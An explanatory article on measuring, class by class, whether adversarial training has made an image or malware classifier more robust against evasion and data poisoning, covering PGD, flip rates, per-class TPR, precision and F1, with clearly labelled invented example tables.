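# Measuring whether adversarial training has made a classifier more robust, class by class

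## Data manipulation, adversarial training and the usual robustness score

A classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, for example photographs into cats, dogs and planes. An attacker can try to make a classifier fail by manipulating either the inputs it classifies or the examples it learns from. A common defence is adversarial training, which trains the classifier on manipulated data so that it learns to classify such data correctly too.

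After attacking and retraining a classifier, researchers mostly use the share of test items it gets right under attack to judge whether it has become harder to attack. This single figure doesn't show which classes improved. If it rises from 40% to 46%, the classifier may have improved on every class, or it may have improved a lot on planes and become worse on cats.

Any comparison starts from the *original model*, the classifier trained on clean data before any attack or defence. Training on data an attacker has manipulated produces a *poisoned model*, and applying the defence produces the *retrained model*.

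### Evasion and poisoning

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes an official taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, *Adversarial Machine Learning*. The March 2025 edition, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, sorts attacks partly by the stage at which the attacker intervenes.

Evasion happens after training, when an attacker alters an input so that the model misclassifies it. In one experiment, researchers fooled a road sign classifier by putting a few black and white stickers on signs, though a person would still recognise the signs.

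In a poisoning attack, the attacker inserts or changes training examples, corrupting what the model learns. In an early attack on spam filters, the attacker wrote spam containing long runs of words that are common in legitimate email. A filter trained on these messages learned to treat those words as signs of spam and flagged more legitimate mail, so the damage fell on one class. Some attackers can also change the labels of training examples. The simplest such attack, label flipping, gives examples the wrong label. Other attackers control only the content, and someone else labels it correctly.

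Any test of evasion has to limit the attacker, who could otherwise swap a photograph of a cat for one of a dog. This limit is called the perturbation budget, ε. For images, it usually means that no pixel may change by more than ε, though all of them may change at once. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into the same flat grey. It raises this against an earlier paper that had reported 70% accuracy at an ε of 0.7, which was possible only because the test attack was weak.

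Real attackers do not keep their changes within a small ε. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain, and found that attackers had manipulated 100 of them. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. Cropping can change many pixels by a large amount, so a good score within a small ε does not show whether a classifier is robust to it.

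### What "targeted" means

The word "targeted" means different things in work on evasion and work on poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues call an evasion attack targeted if the attacker chooses which wrong class the model should output, and untargeted if any wrong class will do. They call a poisoning attack targeted if it changes the model's prediction on a small number of chosen inputs.

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of poisoning, distinguishes attack specificity from error specificity. *Attack specificity* is whether the attacker wants the model to misclassify a specific set of samples or any samples at all. *Error specificity* is whether the attacker wants the model to output a particular class or any class except the true one.

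An attacker who wants a model to misclassify cats in general, no matter as what, has picked a source class. An attacker who wants it to misclassify one photograph of a cat has picked a single input, and one who wants it to answer "dog" whatever the picture shows has picked a target class. Attackers can combine these choices freely. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study poisoning attacks that aim to move one particular test image from its true class to one chosen wrong class while leaving every other prediction unchanged. They count an attack as successful only if the model outputs the chosen class. If the poisoner wanted a cat classified as "dog" and the model answers "frog", the attack has failed.

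In a test set of 10,000 images with ten equal classes, an attack that makes the classifier mislabel every image in one source class can lower overall accuracy by up to 10 percentage points, which is easy to notice. An attack on one image lowers it by at most 0.01 percentage points.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The standard form of adversarial training is a defence against evasion. Mądry and colleagues write it as one optimisation problem inside another:

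$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and x and y for an input and its true label, drawn from the data distribution 𝒟. The loss L grows as the model's output gets further from the true label. S is the set of changes δ that the perturbation budget allows.

Adversarial training solves a min-max problem. For each input, the attacker looks for the allowed change that maximizes the loss. The trainer then looks for weights that minimize the average of these worst-case losses over the data. Ordinary training solves the same problem without the inner maximization.

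This formula does not include classes, so minimizing it does not guarantee that each class gains. A class counts only through its share of the data, and model weights that raise the loss on cats can still improve the objective if they lower the loss on everything else by more.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which runs as follows:

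1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For each pixel, this shows whether making it brighter or darker would raise the loss.
3. Move every pixel by a small fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project back into the budget: if a pixel has moved further than ε from its original value, set it to the nearest allowed value.
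5. Repeat from the second step a fixed number of times.

In symbols, with Π for the projection and sgn for the sign of the gradient, a single round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\right)$$

With a budget of 8, a pixel with the value 100 on the usual scale of 0 to 255 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 103, the step is 2 and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the pixel goes to 105, then 107, then 109. That is out of bounds, so the projection puts it back to 108, where it stays unless the gradient changes sign.

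The name "projected gradient descent" (PGD) is slightly confusing, because the attack increases the classifier's loss by descending the negative of that loss. Vassilev and colleagues describe PGD as minimising the loss function, which is correct only if the loss is the attacker's own.

Mądry and colleagues used these settings (ε of 8, seven steps of size 2) to train on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. For each batch of training images, they ran PGD against the current network, then made an ordinary weight update on the altered images with their correct labels. Each update changed the weights, so the next batch needed a fresh attack. The seven PGD steps add seven gradient computations to every update, so the method takes much more computation than ordinary training.

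How well this trains against the worst case depends on how close PGD gets to the maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images, and the final losses were very close together, with no outliers. They conjecture that no gradient-based attack will do much better. The result is decent evidence but not proof, and they grant that isolated, much worse points may exist. Training with an attack that needs less computation can fail badly. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one big step instead of several small ones, and at larger budgets the networks trained on it overfitted to its narrow range of examples and had no robustness against PGD.

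### The same name for defences against poisoning

When the threat is poisoned training data, "adversarial training" can refer to quite different procedures.

The simplest defence is to run ordinary adversarial training on the poisoned data. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, consider an attacker who slightly perturbs training images but leaves their labels correct, in order to ruin the model's accuracy on clean test images. They prove that if the attacker moved each image by at most ε, the expected loss on the original data is no higher than the worst-case loss within ε of the poisoned data. This is because each original image lies within ε of its poisoned version, so a model that does well everywhere within that distance also does well on the original. In practice the defender has to guess the attacker's ε. The guarantee no longer holds if the guess is too low,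 and the bound may be too loose to be useful if it is too high.

*What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) adapts adversarial training to defend against data poisoning rather than evasion attacks. The method splits each training batch at random into a "poison" part and a "target" part, and draws wrong labels for the targets. It then runs a few steps of a poisoning attack, altering the poison images so that training on them would push the network towards assigning those wrong labels to the targets. Finally, it trains the network on both parts with the correct labels.

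Geiping and colleagues compared ordinary adversarial training with their own method on CIFAR-10, against an attack that poisoned 1% of the training data to make the model misclassify one image. The attack succeeded in all 20 trials against an undefended network, which had 92.0% accuracy on clean images. Ordinary adversarial training with a budget of 8 cut the success rate to 5%, but clean accuracy fell to 77.8%. With the strongest setting of their own method, the success rate was 10% and clean accuracy was 88.6%. The gap between 5% and 10% is one trial in 20, so the only clear difference between the two is in clean accuracy. Two filters that removed suspicious training images did better than both, with no successful attacks and over 91% accuracy, though Geiping and colleagues note that this setting favours filters.

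Neither of these procedures changes the labels. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, argue that conventional adversarial training does not protect adequately against an attacker who flips labels, and propose a method called FLORAL that flips labels during training. They build it on the support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends on a limited number of influential training points. In each round, FLORAL ranks the points by influence, flips the labels of a few chosen at random from the top of the ranking, and updates the model on the result. Bal and colleagues decided against putting label flips into the min-max formula because the inner maximum would pick the points with the largest loss. Those points are far from the boundary, where a wrong label is easy to spot and does less harm.

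Calling a model "adversarially trained" is not very informative unless you also specify what the training perturbed. A model trained to withstand small changes to pixels, for example, has not been trained to handle flipped labels.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and two image datasets

*Clean accuracy* is the share of test items that a model classifies correctly when nobody has tampered with them. Some papers, including Mądry and colleagues' and Tao and colleagues', call it natural accuracy. *Robust accuracy* is the share that it classifies correctly under a stated attack. For evasion, the tester runs the attack on every test image and counts the images that the model still gets right. The meaning shifts slightly in work on poisoning, where Bal and colleagues use the term for accuracy on the test set after an attacker has corrupted the training labels.

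Adversarial training usually raises robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' normally trained network reached 95.2% clean accuracy, and their adversarially trained network reached 87.3%. The adversarially trained network's robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps, all with the same perturbation budget ε. Robust accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the attack and ε, and a stronger attack might lower it further.

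A model can also be robust but useless. Some small networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD gave the same answer to every input, so no attack could change their output. With ten equally common classes, such a network has a clean accuracy and a robust accuracy of 10%. Its robust accuracy is 100% on the class it always predicts and 0% on the other nine.

Much of the evidence about adversarial training comes from two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, each with 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, and researchers normally test on its validation set, which has 50 images per class. Classifying one more image correctly therefore raises a class's score by 0.1 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 2 points on ImageNet.

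The test classes are the same size, so the overall accuracy on either dataset is the unweighted average of the per-class accuracies. Some classes are still harder to defend than others. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that cats in CIFAR-10 are much more vulnerable to attack than the other classes, although the network sees as many images of cats in training as of any other class.

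## Comparing the original, attacked and retrained models

To find out whether adversarial training has made a classifier more robust on the cat class, a tester has to compare scores from different models on different test sets, and can easily compare the wrong ones. The word "attacked" causes some of the confusion. In an evasion test, "the attacked model" is the original model tested on manipulated inputs, while in a poisoning test it is the poisoned model, which has different weights.

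A table with columns headed "original", "attacked" and "retrained" could describe either a poisoning test or an evasion test. Calling the defence "adversarial training" doesn't show which, because *A Behaviour-Informed Approach to Mitigate Data Poisoning Attacks for Machine Learning* (Paracha, 2026) proposes SecureLearn, which uses a form of adversarial training against poisoned data. Suppose the three accuracies are 95%, 5% and 87%. In a poisoning test, this probably means that the defence has undone most of the damage. In an evasion test, the 87% might be the retrained model's accuracy on clean inputs, which doesn't measure robustness.

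### Which models to test on which inputs

A test of evasion involves two models and two kinds of input, which makes four scores for each class.

| | Clean inputs | Inputs attacked afresh against this model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | original clean TPR | original attacked TPR |
| Retrained model | retrained clean TPR | retrained attacked TPR |

The tester runs the attack separately on each model, using that model's own gradients, so the two attacked test sets start from the same images but contain different changes.

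A test of poisoning involves three models. The second column now depends on what the attacker wanted.

| | Clean inputs | The attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | TPR without poisoning | how often the goal occurs anyway |
| Poisoned model | TPR after poisoning | how often the attack succeeds |
| Retrained model | TPR after the defence | how often the attack still succeeds |

The comparison should include the original model's score on the attacker's goal, because a model that nobody has attacked may already make some of the errors the attacker wants. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) study federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. In the attack, some participants relabel all their pictures of one class as another. On CIFAR-10, the model trained without poisoning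 already classified 200 of the 1,000 test images of dogs as cats, but only 16 of the 1,000 planes as birds. If a poisoned model classified 250 dogs as cats, the attack would have added only about 50 errors.

*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusager, 2026) fills in part of this grid for a backdoor attack. The attacker adds a small white square to some training images and labels them all as the target class, so the model learns to output that class when the square is present. Khan and Abusager tested each poisoned model on clean images and on images from the other classes with the square added. The models assigned between 97% and 100% of the images with the square to the target class. The paper does not report this rate for models trained on clean data, which matters little here because a clean model is unlikely to put nearly every image in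 one class because of a small square. The clean rate would be needed if a defence reduced the attack's success rate to 3%, since ordinary mistakes might account for all of that. Khan and Abusager did not test a defence, so they have no results for the bottom row of the grid.

### Damage, gain and cost

Three differences between the four evasion scores describe what happened to a class:

- damage = original clean TPR − original attacked TPR
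- gain = retrained attacked TPR − original attacked TPR
- cost = original clean TPR − retrained clean TPR

The recovery fraction is gain divided by damage. It is 0 if retraining did not change the model's performance on the class when under attack, and 1 if the retrained model performs as well under attack as the original did without an attack. The following numbers are invented and are for a test with a small perturbation budget.

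| Class | Original clean | Original attacked | Retrained clean | Retrained attacked | Damage | Gain | Cost | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | 96 | 40 | 93 | 75 | 56 | 35 | 3 | 63% |
| Cat | 88 | 30 | 76 | 42 | 58 | 12 | 12 | 21% |
| Truck | 95 | 92 | 91 | 89 | 3 | −3 | 4 | −100% |

The attack did about the same damage to planes and cats, but retraining helped planes far more and harmed them less. For trucks, the recovery fraction of −100% is misleading, because they have lost only three points under attack and are still the most robust of the three classes.

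The fraction is also unstable when damage is small. If the choice of test images put the original attacked TPR off by up to two points in either direction, the recovery fraction could range from 61% to 64% for planes and from −500% to −20% for trucks. The error affects both the gain and the damage, and dividing by a small number magnifies it.

Even a perfect measurement would leave a problem. If the attacker is free to leave an input unchanged, a model's attacked TPR cannot exceed its clean TPR. The retrained attacked TPR is therefore at most the original clean TPR minus the cost, and it follows that

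$$\text{gain} \le \text{damage} - \text{cost}$$

For trucks, retraining lowered accuracy on clean images by 4, while the attack lowered the original model's accuracy by 3, so the gain would have been negative even if the attack had no effect on the retrained model. The recovery fraction is below zero whenever the drop from retraining exceeds the drop from the attack.

The recovery fraction, which is the gain from a defence divided by the damage from the attack, is unreliable when the damage is small. Strong attacks on undefended image classifiers usually do too much damage for this to matter, but poisoning often does little. When one of the 50 participants in Tolpegin and colleagues' experiments was malicious, the true positive rate of the source class didn't change for dogs, fell by 0.12 points for trousers and rose by one point for shirts, so the recovery fraction is undefined for dogs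 and meaningless for shirts. Khan and Abusager mislabelled 20% of the training images of clothes, and one of their classifiers, a random forest, lost only 0.2 points of accuracy, or four test images out of 2,000. A defence that got two more images right would have a recovery fraction of 50%, and one that got six more right would have a recovery fraction of 150%. It is better to report gain and damage in percentage points, and to divide one by the other only for classes where the damage is large.

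For poisoning, the poisoned model's clean TPR replaces the original model's attacked TPR in calculating the damage and the gain. Measuring how much the defence itself lowers clean TPR requires one more model, trained with the defence on unpoisoned data. Without that model, it is unclear whether a low clean TPR after retraining is a side effect of the defence or caused by poison that the defence missed.

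Some studies of evasion report an attack success rate instead of the attacked TPR. In *More Is Never Less*, a 2026 paper on malware detectors, the success rate counts only malware that the detector flags before the attacker modifies it, and a separate score covers malware that the detector misses anyway. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of the attack, but the success rate can fall while the detector gets worse. Suppose the original detector catches 80% of malware and the attack gets half of that past it, so its attacked TPR is 40%. If the retrained detector catches only 50% and the attack succeeds on 30% of that, its attacked TPR is 35%. The success rate has fallen by 20 points, but the gain in attacked TPR is −5 points.

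### Reusing old adversarial inputs

Testing the retrained model on adversarial images made against the original model is a serious mistake, even though reusing them is faster than running a new attack. The attack used the original model's gradients to create each image, and retraining has changed those gradients.

In *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, Thakur, Ding and Li (2020) attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that makes a model err, and fooled it on 99% of images. They then retrained the classifier with 50,000 adversarial images added to the training data. The retrained model correctly classified 90% of a set of adversarial test images, but when they ran DeepFool on it, the attack again succeeded on 99% of images. The results were nearly the same with a second attack, Carlini-Wagner.

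This contrast somewhat exaggerates the problem. Neither attack limited the size of the change, and an attacker who can keep enlarging it will eventually fool almost any model, even one that has become much more robust. The 99% does not show whether the attacker needed larger changes than before. In the same study, retraining worked much better against a universal perturbation, a single pattern added to every image, with a limit on how much each pixel could change. This attack fooled the original model on 82% of CIFAR-10 images and the retrained model on 13%.

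Mądry and colleagues compared attacks on their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at a fixed budget. The network classified about 46% of images correctly under 20 steps of PGD, but 64% when the attacker had no direct access to it and had to transfer adversarial images from elsewhere. A tester who used only transferred images would have overestimated its robust accuracy by about 18 points. The overestimate may differ between classes, so reused inputs can also give a wrong picture of which classes gained the most.

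*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends building the attack after the defence is fully specified, and rebuilding it for the new version if the defence changes after the evaluation. This rule also applies to poisoning. Poison optimised against ordinary training tests the defence only against an attacker who doesn't know about it.

Old adversarial inputs are still useful for testing. *Gray-box Adversarial Training*, also from 2018, argues that testing a model only on inputs made against that model gives a false impression of its robustness, because inputs made against earlier versions of the network during training may fool it too. That can happen when the attack on the final model is weak. A tester can add these older inputs to the grid as an extra column, next to the fresh attack.

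### Keeping the test set separate

Retraining creates new ways for test items to leak into the training data. If a tester makes several adversarial versions of each photograph, pools them, and splits the pool at random into training and test sets, versions of the same photograph will end up in both. Each version changes any pixel by at most ε, so two versions differ by at most 2ε at any pixel, and the retrained model is tested on near-copies of images it was trained on. The original model was not trained on those images, so the leak inflates the measured gain in robustness. Splitting the photographs before attacking them avoids this.

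Detectors that are retrained while in use are harder to test, because this month's test items may become next month's training data. *More Is Never Less* retrains each malware detector every month and therefore runs two separate tests. In the first, the attacked malware never enters retraining, so each month's result describes the detector deployed that month. In the second, the attacked versions replace the originals in the data available for retraining, which tests whether the detector stays robust when it learns from attacks. If the two were mixed, it would be impossible to tell whether the detector had become robust or had only been trained on the attacker's samples.

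Choosing a checkpoint on the test set is a less obvious kind of leak. Training saves many versions of the network. If the tester picks the one with the highest robust accuracy on the test set and then reports that accuracy, some of the score is luck. If a class had 1,000 test images and ten checkpoints each had a true TPR of 50% on it, with independent errors, the best of the ten would score about 2.4 points too high on average. With 50 test images, as in ImageNet, it would score about 11 points too high. Checkpoints from one training run share many of their errors, so the real bias should be smaller, but it always favours the model whose checkpoint the tester chose this way, normally the retrained one.

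Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, avoided this by setting aside 10,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images to tune their methods, and used test images only for the results. However, they started from published models that had probably trained on all 50,000 images, which would make the tuning less reliable but would not contaminate the final test.

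### The retrained control

Adversarial training differs from the original training in more than the adversarial inputs. The model usually trains for longer, often with a different learning rate, and always with a different random order of examples. Any of these differences can change a class's TPR. To isolate the effect of the adversarial inputs, a tester needs a control model that starts from the same weights and trains for the same number of updates on unaltered versions of the same images.

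Training the same network twice is enough to change many predictions. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two large networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Both had 78.3% accuracy on ImageNet, yet they disagreed on 10.4% of the validation images. When a smaller network was trained twice, 6.44% of the validation images went from right to wrong between the first run and the second, although the overall error rates were 30.24% and 30.29%. That is an average of about three of the 50 images in each class, and about as many went from wrong to right. The two changes may not balance within a particular class, so a tester without a control could mistakenly attribute the difference to adversarial training.

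Angioni and colleagues came close to including such a control. They took CIFAR-10 models that were already robust and fine-tuned them in several ways for 12 epochs (passes through the data). One method, positive-congruent training (PCT), used clean images and a penalty for departing from an older model's outputs. Another, PCAT, was the same but used adversarial images. The averages below cover ten pairs of models.

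| Change in percentage points | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PCT, compared with the model before fine-tuning | +4.6 | −15.1 |
| PCAT, compared with the model before fine-tuning | +2.6 | −4.4 |
| PCAT, compared with PCT | −2.0 | +10.8 |

The apparent effect of adversarial fine-tuning depends on the baseline. Compared with the model before fine-tuning, it appears to improve clean accuracy and harm robustness, the reverse of its usual effect. Compared with PCT, the adversarial images lowered clean accuracy by two points and raised robust accuracy by almost 11 points.

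PCT is an imperfect control because Angioni and colleagues tuned the penalty strength separately for each method. Their starting models were also unusual because they already had some robustness. An undefended original model has very little, so fine-tuning it on clean images could hardly make it less robust. For such a model, the control would matter more for measuring how much clean accuracy is lost to adversarial training, since extra training may raise clean accuracy and hide part of that loss.

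### Regressions on individual items

A class's TPR can stay the same while the model swaps one set of errors for another. An item-level regression is an input that the original model classified correctly and the retrained model gets wrong. Yan and colleagues call it a negative flip, and the opposite a positive flip. If both rates are shares of all the items in a class, then

$$\text{TPR}_{\text{retrained}} - \text{TPR}_{\text{original}} = \text{positive flip rate} - \text{negative flip rate}$$

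A two-point drop in accuracy on cats could mean that 2% of the cats flipped from right to wrong and none flipped back, or that 12% flipped from right to wrong and 10% from wrong to right. The second case is worse for anyone who relied on the original model's correct answers. The two flip rates also determine whether a change is larger than noise, so a tester should keep the prediction for every item, not just the totals.

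Yan and colleagues tried to reduce negative flips by adding a penalty to the training loss. The penalty grows as the new model's outputs move away from the old model's, and it weighs more heavily on images the old model got right. In the experiment where they trained the same small network twice, the penalty cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the new model's error rate rose from 30.29% to 30.47%.

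Angioni and colleagues count a robustness negative flip when the attack finds no change within the budget that fools the old model but finds one that fools the new model. They attack each model separately, so the two adversarial images can differ. Among seven published robust models for CIFAR-10, replacing one with a more robust one still produced robustness negative flips on roughly 2% to 6% of test images. In one case, robust error fell only from 41.55% to 40.65%. The attack failed on the old model but succeeded on the new one for 126 of the 2,000 test images, and the reverse happened for 144.

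These models differed in architecture and training method, so the flips are not the effect of adversarial training alone, and Angioni and colleagues do not break them down by class. Some flips may not be real regressions, because an attack can miss a weakness in the old model and find the same weakness in the new one. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) rules out this explanation for its own results by using a verification program to prove how small a successful change can be. Adversarial training helped overall, but for several inputs the smallest change that fooled the network became smaller.

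Angioni and colleagues also propose robustness-congruent adversarial training, which continues adversarial training from the new, more robust model with two penalties. One keeps the outputs close to those of the new model, and the other keeps them close to the old model's on adversarial images that the old model classifies correctly. Over the ten updates, the method lowered ordinary negative flips by one percentage point on average, but robustness negative flips by only 0.18 points, or about four images in 2,000. Fine-tuning with PCT raised robustness negative flips by 11 points, so the new method does limit the harm from further fine-tuning.

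If the original model had no defence, few regressions can occur under attack, because it already misclassified most attacked inputs. For example, if it classified only 2% of attacked cat images correctly, at most that 2% can regress. Most regressions will therefore be on clean inputs, which the original model usually classified correctly.

The rate should be computed separately for each class. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) did this in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, for detectors updated to keep up with new apps, without adversarial training. With the simplest update method, 3.17% of malware went from detected to missed, while 0.48% of legitimate apps went from accepted to flagged. Legitimate apps made up 90% of the data, so a single rate for both classes would have been about 0.75%, hiding most of the problem with malware.

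A model with fewer regressions is not necessarily better. Yan and colleagues point out that copying the old model would eliminate regressions entirely. On one of Ghiani and colleagues' datasets, adding PCT cut malware regressions from 2.92% to 1.75%, but the share of malware detected also fell, from 84.9% to 81.3%.

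## True-positive rate, precision and F1 for each class

The comparisons so far have used the TPR, which covers only the items that truly belong to a class. A model can raise its TPR on cats just by predicting "cat" more often, so a tester also has to count how many dogs and planes it now labels as cats.

### The confusion matrix and four scores

A confusion matrix is a table that counts test items by their true class and by the class the model assigned them to. The example in this section is invented. The test set has 600 items of class A, 300 of class B and 100 of class C. With every item attacked, the original model produces this matrix:

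| True class | Assigned to A | Assigned to B | Assigned to C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 360 | 150 | 90 | 600 |
| B | 90 | 150 | 60 | 300 |
| C | 40 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 490 | 320 | 190 | 1,000 |

The correct answers lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. They add up to 550, so robust accuracy is 55%.

To score a single class, the tester sets it against all the others together. Grandini, Bagli and Visani (2020), in *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification*, describe how to do this by relabelling the cells of the matrix for each class in turn. For class C, the cells are:

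- true positives (TP): the 40 items of C that the model assigned to C
- false negatives (FN): the other 60 items in C's row, which the model assigned to A or B
- false positives (FP): the other 150 items in C's column, which belong to A or B
- true negatives (TN): the remaining 750 items

Four scores follow from these counts:

$$\text{TPR} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

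$$\text{FPR} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

The model correctly identifies 40 of the 100 items in class C, so its TPR is 0.40. It predicts C 190 times and is right 40 times, so its precision is 0.21. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of items outside the class that the model assigns to it, here 150 of 900, or 0.17. F1 is 80/290, or 0.28.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and TPR, so it is closer to the lower of the two than their ordinary average is. Grandini and colleagues compare a model that has 80% on both with one that has 60% precision and a TPR of 100%. The ordinary average is 80% for both models, but the second model's F1 is 75%. If a model never assigns anything to a class, its precision for that class is 0/0, which is undefined, while the formula above gives an F1 of 0.

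Tolpegin and colleagues call the TPR "class recall", and papers on image classifiers often call it "class-wise accuracy". The second name is ambiguous, because "accuracy on C" could also mean the share of all items that the model correctly identifies as C or not C. In the example that share is 79%, but the 750 true negatives counted as correct include 240 items of A and B that the model confused with each other, and a model that never answered C would get 90%.

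Papers also differ in whether they put the true classes in the rows or columns of the matrix. Grandini and colleagues use rows, as here, while Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, and Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, use columns. Jin, Wu and colleagues also set the diagonal to zero and divide each count by the size of the true class, so each column adds up to that class's error rate.

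Anyone who mistakes the true classes for the predicted classes in a matrix of counts swaps the TPR and the precision of every class. Class C would then appear to have a TPR of 0.21 and a precision of 0.40. Accuracy and F1 are the same either way, so they can't be used to detect the mistake. A reader who knows the class sizes can detect it by checking the totals. On the CIFAR-10 test set, the counts for each true class must add up to 1,000.

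### A retrained model that does worse on one class

The next table adds the other three tests needed to study evasion. Each cell lists how many items the model assigned to A, B and C, in that order.

| True class | Original, clean | Original, attacked | Retrained, clean | Retrained, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (600 items) | 570, 20, 10 | 360, 150, 90 | 558, 30, 12 | 510, 70, 20 |
| B (300 items) | 15, 270, 15 | 90, 150, 60 | 27, 255, 18 | 75, 210, 15 |
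| C (100 items) | 5, 5, 90 | 40, 20, 40 | 15, 10, 75 | 55, 25, 20 |

These counts give the following scores.

| Class | Score | Original, clean | Original, attacked | Retrained, clean | Retrained, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Accuracy | 0.930 | 0.550 | 0.888 | 0.740 |
| A | TPR | 0.950 | 0.600 | 0.930 | 0.850 |
| A | Precision | 0.966 | 0.735 | 0.930 | 0.797 |
| A | FPR | 0.050 | 0.325 | 0.105 | 0.325 |
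| A | F1 | 0.958 | 0.661 | 0.930 | 0.823 |
| B | TPR | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.850 | 0.700 |
| B | Precision | 0.915 | 0.469 | 0.864 | 0.689 |
| B | FPR | 0.036 | 0.243 | 0.057 | 0.136 |
| B | F1 | 0.908 | 0.484 | 0.857 | 0.694 |
| C | TPR | 0.900 | 0.400 | 0.750 | 0.200 |
| C | Precision | 0.783 | 0.211 | 0.714 | 0.364 |
| C | FPR | 0.028 | 0.167 | 0.033 | 0.039 |
| C | F1 | 0.837 | 0.276 | 0.732 | 0.258 |

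Accuracy under attack rises from 55% to 74%, which most papers would report as a success. The TPR under attack rises by 25 points for A and by 20 for B. For C it halves, from 0.40 to 0.20. An attacker who wants the model to miss items of C used to succeed with 60 out of 100 and now succeeds with 80. C also pays the highest price on clean inputs, where its TPR falls by 15 points, compared with two for A and five for B. (The macro average of the three attacked TPRs still rises, from 0.50 to 0.58.)

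C's F1 hardly registers any of this. It goes from 0.276 to 0.258, and a tester who looked only at F1 would conclude that C was about as robust as before. The reason is that C's precision rose from 0.21 to 0.36 while its TPR fell. Opitz writes F1 in a form that makes the arithmetic easy to follow:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{\text{items in the class} + \text{items assigned to the class}}$$

The F1 for class C is 80/(100 + 190) for the original model and 40/(100 + 55) for the retrained model. The numerator halves because the retrained model finds 20 fewer items of C. The denominator also nearly halves, because the retrained model predicts C only 55 times instead of 190, with 115 fewer false positives.

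The drop in false positives is a real improvement, and for some uses it would be worth the lost true positives. If each prediction of C sent someone out to check, 115 fewer false alarms might matter more than 20 extra misses. But F1 already implies a trade-off between the two. With 20 fewer true positives, the model would have needed 125 fewer false positives to keep C's F1 at 0.276, which is 6.25 for each extra miss. Nobody chose that rate, which follows from the original model's counts and would change if they did.

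An F1 score on its own also says little about the TPR. Precision cannot exceed 1, and putting that limit into the harmonic mean gives

$$\text{TPR} \ge \frac{F_1}{2 - F_1}$$

An F1 of 0.26 is compatible with any TPR from 0.15 to 1. The range is narrower when F1 is high, and an F1 of 0.95 requires a TPR of at least 0.90. Classes that do badly under attack have a low F1, so F1 is least informative about the TPR for the classes where a tester most needs to know it.

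Precision alone is also insufficient. In *Model validation in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) construct a three-class confusion matrix in which two classes have the same precision, 83.3%, but TPRs of 90% and 50%. They conclude that locating the errors requires class-specific results. This suggests reporting each class's TPR and precision side by side for attacked inputs, with F1 optional.

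### Where the errors go

The TPR of class C shows only what share of the class's items the model missed. The off-diagonal cells of the confusion matrix show which classes the model assigned those items to. Subtracting the original model's confusion matrix under attack from the retrained model's gives the change in each cell.

| True class | Assigned to A | Assigned to B | Assigned to C |
|---|---|---|---|
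| A | +150 | −80 | −70 |
| B | −15 | +60 | −45 |
| C | +15 | +5 | −20 |

Of the 20 items of C that the retrained model no longer recognises, 15 are now classified as A and five as B, in net terms. Which class the missed items are assigned to may well matter more than the TPR. If C is pedestrians, A is empty road and B is cyclists, a car would probably still brake for a pedestrian it had mistaken for a cyclist.

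Under attack, the number of C items wrongly assigned to A rises from 40 with the original model to 55 with the retrained one. This increase is visible only in that cell of the confusion matrix, not in any score for class A. A's false-positive rate stays at 0.325, because the number of B items wrongly assigned to A falls from 90 to 75, leaving the total at 130. A's precision even rises, because the retrained model finds more of the true A items.

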